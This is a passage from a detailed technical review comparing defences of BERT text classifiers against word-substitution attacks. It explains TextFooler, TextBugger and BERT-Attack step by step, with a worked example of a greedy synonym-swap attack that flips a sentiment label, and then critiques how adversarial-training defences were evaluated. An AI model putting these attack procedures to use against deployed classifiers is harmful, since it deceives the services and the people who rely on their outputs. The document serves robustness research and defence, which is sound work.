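# Comparing defences of BERT text classifiers under the same synonym-substitution attacks

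## How word-substitution attacks on text classifiers work

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A word-substitution attack replaces some words of an input with near-synonyms to change the classifier's answer, and is meant to preserve the meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence after the attacker changed "perfect" to "spotless".

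Between 2018 and 2021 researchers proposed many defences for BERT classifiers, from extra training on altered texts to methods that come with a mathematical proof. Each group tested its own method under its own conditions, so the published figures do not show which defence works best. Later studies compared the defences under the same attacks.

### The classifier and its embeddings

BERT learns general English before it learns any particular task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 word pieces, each a common word or a fragment of a rarer one.

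The model looks up each piece in a table to get its embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the piece. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, this vector has 768 numbers. The model adds two more vectors to it, one for the piece's position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers then mix the vectors, so that each piece's vector depends on all the other pieces.

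To turn this into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer. BERT places a special symbol in front of every text, and the final vector for that symbol, C, stands for the text as a whole. The new layer multiplies C by a table of weights W, with one row for each category, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The developer then fine-tunes the model by training W and all 110 million of BERT's existing parameters together on labelled examples. Researchers measure every defence against an undefended model, which is a BERT classifier with only this fine-tuning.

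### Why text is harder to attack than images

Training uses the loss, a measure of the model's error. For each number in the model, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. An attacker can calculate gradients for an input in the same way. With an image, the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the result is still an image.

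A word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, because there is nothing between "good" and "fine". Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker who can see inside the model can work out which shift of an embedding would raise the loss most, but the shifted vector will almost never match a real word, and moving to the nearest one may undo the effect. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested this method on IMDB film reviews. Shifting embeddings along the gradient and then moving to the nearest words flipped 36.2% of a small neural network's answers, against 90.5% for the paper's own attack, which edits words directly. Some of that gap may come from the paper's attack also being able to misspell words. A defender can train on shifted vectors that match no real word, and one family of defences does so.

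Many attackers cannot see inside the model, so researchers usually assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker can only submit texts and read the labels and probabilities that come back. This is realistic for some commercial services. Li and colleagues, for example, attacked online sentiment tools that return a confidence value with each label. A score-based attack uses these values to choose its next word swap.

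An attacker cannot feasibly try every combination of substitutions. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For a 20-word review with ten synonyms per word, that is about 670 billion billion.

### A greedy attack, step by step

Most attackers therefore search greedily, making the best single swap they can find and then looking for the next. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later work has followed. This example of how TextFooler works is invented, including the candidate words and probabilities. The classifier gives the review "A gripping story with superb acting" a 0.96 probability of being positive.

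The attacker first finds out which words matter, by deleting each in turn and asking the classifier again. The importance of a word is the drop in the probability of the correct label:

importance(w) = p(full text) − p(text without w)

Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.70, so its importance is 0.26. Deleting "gripping" lowers it to 0.81, so its importance is 0.15. Deleting "acting" or "story" barely changes the probability. When a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. The attacker skips stop words such as "a" and "with".

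TextFooler next looks for replacements for the top word, "superb". It starts with the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It drops candidates with a different part of speech, such as "superbly". It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. It drops candidates that change the sentence's vector too much, such as "extravagant", and tests the rest on the classifier.

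| Text sent to the classifier (invented) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A gripping story with excellent acting | 0.95 |
| A gripping story with marvellous acting | 0.91 |
| A gripping story with sumptuous acting | 0.64 |
| A riveting story with sumptuous acting | 0.60 |
| An exciting story with sumptuous acting | 0.66 |
| A poignant story with sumptuous acting | 0.43 |

None of the first three swaps changes the label, so the attacker keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, "sumptuous", and goes on to the next word on the list, "gripping". Replacing "gripping" with "poignant" brings the probability below one half, so the label flips to negative and the attack stops. If several candidates had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that left the sentence closest to the original.

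The attacker has used 13 queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and six for the swaps. If each of the four content words had three usable replacements, checking every combination would have taken 255. The difference grows quickly with the length of the text, but a greedy attacker never reverses a swap, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. "Sumptuous acting" also shows why critics doubt that many substitutions preserve meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimated from human ratings that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning.

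On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, Jin and colleagues used this procedure to reduce BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, changing 22.0% of the words on average. Much of that drop depended on the ranking step. When they picked words at random and changed the same share of each text, accuracy fell only to 80.8%. Yoo and colleagues found that ranking had a much smaller effect on Yelp reviews, where one version of the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time with ranking and 29.9% with a random order. Their random attacker could keep going until it ran out of words, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies, because ranking matters most when the attacker may change only a few words.

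### TextBugger and BERT-Attack

Two other attacks recur in the comparisons of defences. Both follow the same greedy pattern, but they find their replacements elsewhere.

TextBugger, the older of the two, mixes word swaps with deliberate misspellings. For each important word, it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". The attacker keeps the edit that lowers the confidence most. Before ranking words, TextBugger ranks sentences by how strongly each one alone supports the original label, which reduces the number of queries on long texts.

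Li and colleagues attribute the effect of misspellings to older classifiers' fixed vocabulary. Any word outside it receives the same "unknown" vector, so a typo in effect erases the word. BERT instead splits words outside its vocabulary into pieces, so a misspelled word becomes a series of fragments. The 2018 tests covered simpler models and ten online services and programs, but not BERT.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to suggest substitute words. It ranks the words in a text by replacing each one with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then feeds the complete sentence to a BERT model that has not been fine-tuned for the task and takes the most likely predictions at each position as candidates. The target word stays visible at this stage because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model could just as well predict "dog". One pass through BERT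 yields candidates for every position, so the method needs little computation. On AG News, it reduced accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% with 357.

The candidates fit their context better than entries from a fixed list, but they may not keep the original word's meaning. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the attack filters out known antonyms in sentiment tasks, but the paper that introduced it reports that opposites and irrelevant words still get through. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier's label for a film review changed from positive to negative when "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend".

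### Four measures

Researchers describe the outcome of an attack with four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker has tried to alter them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attacker succeeded, and query count is the average number of times the attacker queried the model per text. A good defence raises accuracy under attack and query count and lowers attack success rate, without changing clean accuracy.

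*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the TextDefender benchmark, reports that an undefended BERT on AG News had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy of 19.1% under TextFooler. These two figures roughly determine the attack's success rate. Out of 1,000 texts, the model classifies 945 correctly before the attack, and the attacker ignores the other 55. After the attack, 191 are still correct, so the attacker has flipped 945 − 191 = 754 texts, and the success rate is 754 / 945, or 79.8%. The published figure is 79.6%, presumably because the researchers measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and ran the attack on a random 1,000 texts. The attacker needed 317.4 queries on average.

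The attack success rate leaves out texts the model misclassified before the attack, so it can make a defence that lowers clean accuracy look better than it is. Suppose two defended models both keep 40% accuracy under attack, but one has a clean accuracy of 95% and the other 80%. The attack success rates are 58% and 50%, so the model with lower clean accuracy looks harder to attack. Accuracy under attack also has a limitation, because it counts the texts that one particular search failed to flip. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, a greedy search that tried every remaining word at each step succeeded 39.5% of the time. Following the eight best partial solutions at once raised this to 42.7% with the same permitted swaps.

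### Why results from separate papers could not be compared

Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's rules, and before 2021 each paper set its own. The list of permitted synonyms makes the largest difference. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same undefended BERT on Yelp reviews, changing only the source of the replacement words and how they filtered them. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with neighbours from word vectors, on 54.3% with WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and on 91.9% with HowNet, which groups words by shared units of meaning. The same defence would have looked far stronger against the first list than against the third.

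Stricter filters also lower an attack's success rate. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) kept TextFooler's search but required closer synonyms and greater similarity between the original and altered sentences, and added a grammar check. Its success rate on short film reviews dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%. They also found that the advantage Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler over an earlier attack came from looser filters. The earlier attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines texts. Under identical filters, it succeeded more often than TextFooler, 95.0% to 91.1%, though it needed about 40 times as many queries.

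The same attack can have different rules in different papers. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues require a replacement word to have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, on a scale where 1 means that the two word vectors point the same way. Hauser and colleagues, who ran the attack from the TextAttack software, list the limit as 0.5. They also list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack may change at most 40% of the words, while TextFooler has no such cap.

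Budgets also varied. A particle-swarm search reached 47.2% on the Yelp reviews with word-vector synonyms, but it used about 20,000 queries per success, compared with 189 for the greedy attack. The greedy attack does better under a tight query limit. According to Li and colleagues, most authors had also tested their defence against very few attacks, so nobody could tell whether a defence that withstood one attack would withstand another. Their benchmark set the same limits on synonyms, changed words and queries for every attack.

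Differences in the test texts and fine-tuned models also add noise. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, an open-source toolkit, partly so that researchers could rerun published attacks in one setting. Their rerun of TextFooler against BERT succeeded on 79.5% of AG News texts, compared with 86.7% in the original paper, and on all 100 IMDB reviews, compared with 85.0%. Undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 12.5% in Jin and colleagues' paper and 19.1% in the 2021 benchmark, so a defence that scored 19% would appear to gain more than six points over the first figure and nothing over the second.

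## Training with shifted embeddings: the methods and their authors' own tests

Four of the defences in Li and colleagues' TextDefender benchmark work on embeddings instead of words: PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. The first three use gradients to shift the embeddings of every training text in the direction that most raises the classifier's loss, then train the classifier to give the correct label anyway. InfoBERT uses the same kind of gradient only to choose which words the classifier should rely on. None needs a list of synonyms, so a defender does not have to guess which replacements an attacker will use.

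### The min-max objective

The idea comes from research on images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the small change to an input that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find model parameters that keep this worst loss low. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, wrote the same objective for language models, with the change added to the embeddings:

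min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

- θ stands for all the parameters of the classifier f.
- E is the average over the training examples, each of which has a text and its correct label y.
- X is the table of the text's embeddings, with one row per word piece. For a text of 20 pieces in BERT-base, it holds 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers.
- δ is the shift, a table of the same shape as X.
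- ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, called the Frobenius norm: the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers.
- ε is the perturbation radius, the greatest length that δ may have.
- L is the loss, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to y.

No formula gives the worst shift directly, so the training procedure approaches it in steps:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, calculated at the current shift δₜ. Dividing gₜ by its length leaves only its direction, and the step size α sets how far to move. The projection Π scales the result back to length ε if it is longer than that and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

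Suppose δ has only two components and starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and the gradient is (3, 4) at every step. The gradient has length 5, so each step adds (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. After two steps the shift is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2, which is the radius. A third step would take it to (0.18, 0.24), with length 0.3, so the projection shrinks it back to (0.12, 0.16).

The radius limits the shift across the whole text, so words in a longer text can move less on average. Li and colleagues report that AG News items average 44 words and IMDB reviews 208. If each word were one token and the shift were spread evenly, a radius of 0.6 would move each embedding by 0.09 in the average news item and 0.04 in the average review.

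Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can shift embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only edit text, because most of the shifted embeddings match no word. The argument holds only within the radius ε, so the training does not cover synonyms whose embeddings lie farther than ε from that of the original word.

### How the four methods work

PGD-K is the most direct way to train on this objective. The letters stand for projected gradient descent and K for the number of steps, although the steps climb the loss. For each batch of texts, the training procedure does the following:

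1. It looks up the embeddings X and sets the shift to zero or to a small random value.
2. It runs the shifted text through the classifier, calculates the gradient for the shift and takes one projected step. It does this K times.
3. It runs the text through once more with the final shift, calculates the gradient for the parameters and updates them.

The last step treats the shifted text as an ordinary training example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies this with Danskin's theorem from optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes the true worst case has been found, but K steps only approximate it.

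Calculating the gradient for the shift also gives the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD-K discards the parameter gradient at every step but the last, while FreeLB (Free Large-Batch) keeps it. FreeLB starts from a random shift δ₀. At each of K steps, it calculates the loss at the current shift, adds 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, and moves the shift by one projected step. It then updates the parameters once, using the total. An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every step, so each shift had been fitted to parameters that had since changed.

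FreeLB trains the classifier on K versions of each text with shifts of different sizes, as if the batch were K times larger. The shifts run from δ₀ to δₖ₋₁, because FreeLB updates the shift once more after collecting the last gradient and doesn't train on the result. With K = 2, the classifier trains on a random shift and on the same shift after one update.

Zhu and colleagues also keep the dropout pattern fixed during the K steps. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and if the pattern changed at every step, each step would improve the shift for a slightly different network. They tested this on RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT with a revised pretraining procedure. On RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's median score was 85.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1 with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.1 with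 FreeLB and fixed dropout.

Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training (TA-VAT) builds on FreeLB. In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) object that older methods start from a random shift, without using information about the same word from earlier batches, and set a single limit for the whole text, without distinguishing important words from trivial ones. They add a second shift, η, to FreeLB's shift δ and train on X + δ + η.

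The starting values of η come from a table with one row for each word piece in the vocabulary. When "superb" appears in a batch, its part of η starts from the row for "superb", and after K steps the procedure writes the new value back to the table. Each word's part of η also gets its own step, followed by a scaling factor:

factor for word i = ‖ηᵢ‖ / (largest ‖ηⱼ‖ in the text)

If the shift for "superb" has length 0.10 and the shift for "with" has length 0.02, their factors are 1 and 0.2, so the procedure keeps "with" closer to its original embedding. Finally, it projects η as a whole back to the radius ε. Because it limits δ and η separately, the combined shift can reach 2ε, twice what FreeLB allows at the same setting.

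InfoBERT leaves the embeddings unshifted and adds two terms to the training objective. Both use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells about B and is zero when the two are unrelated. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, train the classifier to make this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y; T) − nβ · Σ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + λ · Σ I(Tⱼ; C)

Y is the label, T the embeddings of a text with n word pieces, Xᵢ the piece at position i, and Tᵢ its embedding. C is BERT's final vector for the whole text. The first term corresponds to ordinary fine-tuning, and β and λ set the weights of the added terms.

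The second term, the information bottleneck regulariser, penalises embeddings for carrying detail about the exact word, on the theory that the classifier then reacts less when an attacker swaps the word for a similar one. Wang and colleagues estimate the penalty from squared distances between embeddings, so in effect it draws the embeddings closer together. They also prove a bound on how much information about the label an attack can remove, which tightens as I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) falls. However, the bound includes a constant that does not shrink with the penalty, so it gives no guarantee for any particular text.

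The last term, the anchored feature regulariser, trains C to share more information with a selection of stable words than with the rest. To select them, the procedure ranks words by the length of the loss gradient with respect to each word's embedding. Words with the longest gradients are easy to attack, while those with the shortest, mostly stop words and punctuation, carry little information. In their tests on sentence pairs, Wang and colleagues kept the words between the 50th and 90th percentiles. In "Two woman playing poker", the selection favoured words such as "playing" and "poker".

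Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, criticise where InfoBERT places its bottleneck. InfoBERT compresses the embeddings before BERT has combined them, although a word's meaning depends on the words around it. They put a bottleneck after BERT's last layer instead.

### Training cost

Most of the computation in training comes from forward passes through the network, which calculate the loss, and backward passes, which calculate the gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning uses one of each per update.

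| Method | Forward-backward pairs per update | With K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| PGD-K | K + 1 | 4 |
| FreeLB | K | 3 |
| TA-VAT | K | 3 |
| InfoBERT | about 2 | about 2 |

Zhu and colleagues count K pairs of forward and backward passes for PGD-K. These cover the search for the shift, and the parameter update adds one more pair. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) also describe the computation needed for this kind of training as growing with the number of gradient steps, which discourages long searches.

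TA-VAT has two shifts but needs no extra passes, since both are added to the same embeddings and so have the same gradient. Li and Qiu conclude that their method has no overhead compared with earlier ones, but it does use more memory. For BERT-base, the table of stored shifts holds about 23 million numbers, a fifth of the model's parameter count.

InfoBERT needs one forward and backward pass to rank the words and another to update the parameters. Wang and colleagues report that it took a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB. Combining the two methods, which they also tested, removes the saving.

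### What the original papers tested

PGD-K was not originally tested on BERT, because the 2017 work on images came out before BERT did. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on language models, but they write that they shifted their focus from the security benefits of adversarial training to generalisation, meaning accuracy on unaltered texts that the model has not seen.

The main test of FreeLB was GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks with a combined score. FreeLB raised that score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa. The BERT gain came mostly from a few tasks. RTE rose from 66.4 to 70.1, while SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, rose only from 93.5 to 93.6. SST-2 is the GLUE task most like the ones that word-substitution attackers usually target.

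The paper tests robustness to shifted embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 gradient steps to search around each text for the largest rise in loss, and included only texts that every model had classified correctly. On CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise for RoBERTa-large was 0.00061 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 with PGD and 0.00014 with FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest rise on the two other datasets they used. These results show that the loss is flatter near the original embeddings with FreeLB, but the test did not include word substitutions.

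Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both remark that earlier work on shifted embeddings had aimed at generalisation, so using FreeLB as a defence against synonym attacks was a new application. Li and Qiu also aimed mainly at generalisation with TA-VAT. Their main result is a rise in BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the figures in their paper are not quite consistent. They list test scores for eight of the nine tasks, and TA-VAT's average over those eight is 0.4 points higher than FreeLB's. To reach 80.9 overall, TA-VAT would need about 76 on the missing task, where Zhu and colleagues reported 65.1 for both BERT-base and FreeLB.

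Li and Qiu ran one word-substitution attack, TextFooler on IMDB reviews:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT-base | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 | 6.1% |
| TA-VAT | 98.9% | 15.8% | 2,093 | 17.3% |

TA-VAT raised accuracy under attack by only 2.2 points, although the attacker needed nearly twice as many queries and had to change almost three times as many words. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the defended and undefended results probably come from different experiments. The undefended figures imply an attack success rate of 85.0%, exactly what Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler on IMDB, so Li and Qiu may have copied them. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Qiu report clean accuracies on IMDB of 95.0% for BERT and 95.7% for TA-VAT. TA-VAT lowered the attack success rate, which allows for the difference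 in clean accuracy, only from 85.0% to 84.0%.

InfoBERT was designed mainly for robustness, unlike FreeLB and TA-VAT. Wang and colleagues tested it on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in three ways. One test used Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead language models. BERT-large trained only on ordinary sentence pairs scored 26.5%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. FreeLB raised this to 27.4% and InfoBERT to 28.7%. Another test was question answering with distracting sentences added to the passages, on which RoBERTa-large scored 72.9 with ordinary training, 76.3 with FreeLB and 78.5 with InfoBERT.

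The remaining test used TextFooler, on two collections of sentence pairs called SNLI and MNLI. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each, ran the attack against undefended BERT-large and undefended RoBERTa-large, and saved the altered texts. They then gave the same saved texts to every model. These are the results for BERT-large on SNLI:

| Training of BERT-large | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on texts altered to fool undefended BERT-large | Accuracy on texts altered to fool undefended RoBERTa-large |
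|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| InfoBERT | 91.7% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| FreeLB | 92.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| InfoBERT and FreeLB together | 92.2% | 50.8% | 52.6% |

The rise from 0.0% to 36.7% overstates the benefit of the defence, because the undefended model scores zero on texts whose substitutions the attacker chose to fool it. Other models get many of these texts right, and undefended RoBERTa-large scored 56.6% on them. The last column is a fairer comparison, because the attacker had not tuned those texts to any version of BERT-large. There, InfoBERT gained half a point and FreeLB 5.6 points.

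The defended models themselves were not attacked either. A real attacker would query the InfoBERT classifier and search for words that fool it, so these figures don't measure accuracy under attack in the usual sense. They are early evidence that FreeLB helps against synonym substitution, from a paper that used it as a baseline to improve on.

### The size of FreeLB's shifts

Later papers disagree about how far FreeLB originally shifted the embeddings. Li and colleagues write that researchers usually set ε to a very small value, give 0.01 as an example and cite the FreeLB paper for it. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, also say that they follow the original settings, but their values of ε run from 0.15 to 0.6. The answer is in the appendix of the FreeLB paper, where Zhu and colleagues list the best settings for each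 GLUE task:

| Task | What the model decides | Radius ε | Step size α | Steps K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
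| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.2 | 0.025 | 3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |

Abouzaid and colleagues give the typical range correctly. The radius was 0.01 only for WNLI, and it was 15 to 60 times larger on the other eight tasks. The two figures measure the same quantity, since Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use the same objective, projection and Frobenius norm over the whole text.

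The FreeLB paper also uses 0.01 in a different sense. For the search with 2,000 steps, Zhu and colleagues describe a radius of 0.01‖X‖, or 1% of the length of the text's embeddings taken together. If that length were 20, the radius would be 0.2. This may be where the confusion began, although Li and colleagues do not say which setting they had in mind. The size of the radius matters because their variant, FreeLB++, removes the projection and takes many more steps, and a starting point of 0.01 makes that change look larger than it was.

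The radius is also only an upper limit. By the formula in the published algorithm, FreeLB's random starting shift typically has a length of about 0.58ε, which is 0.35 for SST-2. Since K = 2, training uses only one other shift, a single step of 0.1 away, so no shift gets much beyond 0.45. The small number of steps therefore limits the shifts, in addition to the projection. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) likewise attributes the small shifts of FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT to a default of three steps. That figure is right for InfoBERT only when it is combined with FreeLB, for which Wang and colleagues used a radius of 0.2 or 0.3. Abouzaid and colleagues used three steps throughout, while Zhu and colleagues used two on five of the nine tasks.

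The published FreeLB settings do not cover BERT-base, which affects every later comparison on that model. The table is for the RoBERTa experiments, and the launch scripts that Zhu and colleagues released are for RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT. Researchers who wanted to reproduce FreeLB on BERT-base had to choose their own radius or borrow one from a model with different embeddings.

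## Synonym training, altered inputs and proofs: the methods and their authors' own tests

Most defences from the same years deal with the word swaps themselves, unlike FreeLB and the other embedding methods. Some train the classifier on swapped words, some alter or check each incoming text, and some come with a proof that no swap from a stated list can change the classifier's answer. Some authors never tested their method on BERT.

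### Adding attacked texts to the training data

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest of these defences. The developer fine-tunes a classifier, attacks it on its own training texts and collects the altered texts that fooled it. The developer then adds these to the training set with their original labels and trains the classifier again. The altered review from earlier, "A poignant story with sumptuous acting", would be added as a positive review.

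Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, point out that the added texts cover only a tiny part of the combinations an attacker can try. They also found that testing this defence on saved attack texts, a common method, is misleading. They ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on IMDB reviews and saved the altered texts, of which that classifier got 3.5% right. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed and adding no defence. The new model classified 76.6% of the saved texts correctly, but its accuracy fell to 1.6% when they attacked it directly. The TextFooler test of InfoBERT also used saved texts.

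Their own method, MixADA, adds blends of training examples to the attacked texts:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the internal vectors of two texts at layer 7, 9 or 12 of BERT, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first text is positive, the second is negative and λ is 0.8, training pushes the classifier towards rating the blend 80% likely to be positive and 20% likely to be negative. Either text can be an original or an attacked one. One version blends the vectors of all the word pieces, and the other blends only the vector of the special symbol that stands for the whole text.

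Si and colleagues tested the method with TextFooler and with PWWS, a greedy attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. These are the accuracies under attack on 488 IMDB reviews:

| Training | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.2% | 1.6% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Augmentation only | 25.8% | 3.1% | 24.8% | 12.5% |
| Blending only, all word pieces | 43.2% | 0.0% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
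| MixADA, all word pieces | 51.0% | 4.5% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| MixADA, special symbol only | 60.9% | 17.4% | 55.1% | 49.2% |

The paper's headline result is RoBERTa's rise from 6.4% to 51.8% under TextFooler. BERT reached only 17.4% under the same attack, and augmentation alone hardly helped it. The MixADA figures also come from a favourable setting, because Si and colleagues trained each defended model on examples from the same attack they tested it with.

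### Attacking the model while it trains

Augmentation attacks the classifier once, but the classifier's weak points change as it trains. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, therefore tried online training, which attacks the current model at every step and fills half of each batch with the altered texts. They compared it with augmentation, which they call offline, and with a method needing less computation, which adds copies of each training text with random synonym swaps, chosen without running the classifier.

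They used TextFooler and a new attack called BFF (best-first search over a factorised graph). BFF keeps a queue of the partly altered texts it has tried and continues from the one for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. Unlike a greedy attack, it can go back to an earlier version when further substitutions don't help.

Ivgi and Berant allowed the same word swaps in training and testing. They started from the synonym dictionary of the genetic attack, dropped swaps that changed the part of speech or made the sentence much less likely according to GPT-2, and let the attacker change at most 10% of the words. A text counted as robust only if both TextFooler and BFF failed to flip the model's prediction within 2,000 queries. These rules restrict the attacker more than usual, which is why undefended BERT kept 41.2% accuracy under attack on IMDB.

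| Training of BERT-base | Accuracy under both attacks, IMDB | Training time, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 49.0% | 56 |
| Offline, BFF | 54.3% | 60 |
| Eight random swapped copies per text | 60.9% | 8 |
| Online, TextFooler | 67.4% | 58 |
| Online, best of 1,000 random copies | 68.5% | 249 |
| Online, BFF | 78.9% | 271 |

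Online training with BFF gave the best result, but it took 271 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Training on randomly altered copies beat offline augmentation with a fraction of the computation, so the slow search gave no benefit when the attacker ran it only once.

Ivgi and Berant write that search-based training dramatically outperforms FreeLB, but on IMDB that is true only of online training. FreeLB beat both offline augmentation and random copies on that dataset, and took less than twice the ordinary training time. On their two other datasets, offline augmentation did better than FreeLB.

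In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) sought a method that takes less computation than attacking the classifier at every training step. Their method, Attacking to Training (A2T), attacks the classifier before each pass through the data and stops when the number of altered texts reaches 20% of the training set. In their test on IMDB, attacking a larger share did not make the model more robust.

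They also made the attack faster. Instead of deleting words one at a time, as TextFooler does, A2T ranks them all with one gradient calculation:

importance(w) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂eₖ|

The sum runs over the components eₖ of the word's embedding. If the gradient for "superb" were (0.3, −0.5) and the one for "with" were (0.1, 0), their importances would be 0.8 and 0.1. A2T also compares sentences with a smaller model. It took 5,988 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

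For BERT on IMDB, A2T training lowered the success rate of its own attack from 42.9% to 12.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. TextFooler's success rate fell less, from 85.0% to 66.0%. It barely changed on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, from 91.6% to 90.6%, and rose on Yelp from 55.9% to 57.9%. The defence again looked much stronger when tested on saved texts. The A2T model correctly classified 94.0% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool undefended BERT, but TextFooler still flipped two thirds of reviews when it attacked the A2T model itself.

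### Training on the region between synonyms

Two other methods train on the space between synonyms. If the embeddings of "superb", "excellent" and "marvellous" are three points, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them is a triangle. This region is called the convex hull, and with more points it is a many-sided shape.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which trains the classifier on the worst point in each word's hull. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings vⱼ:

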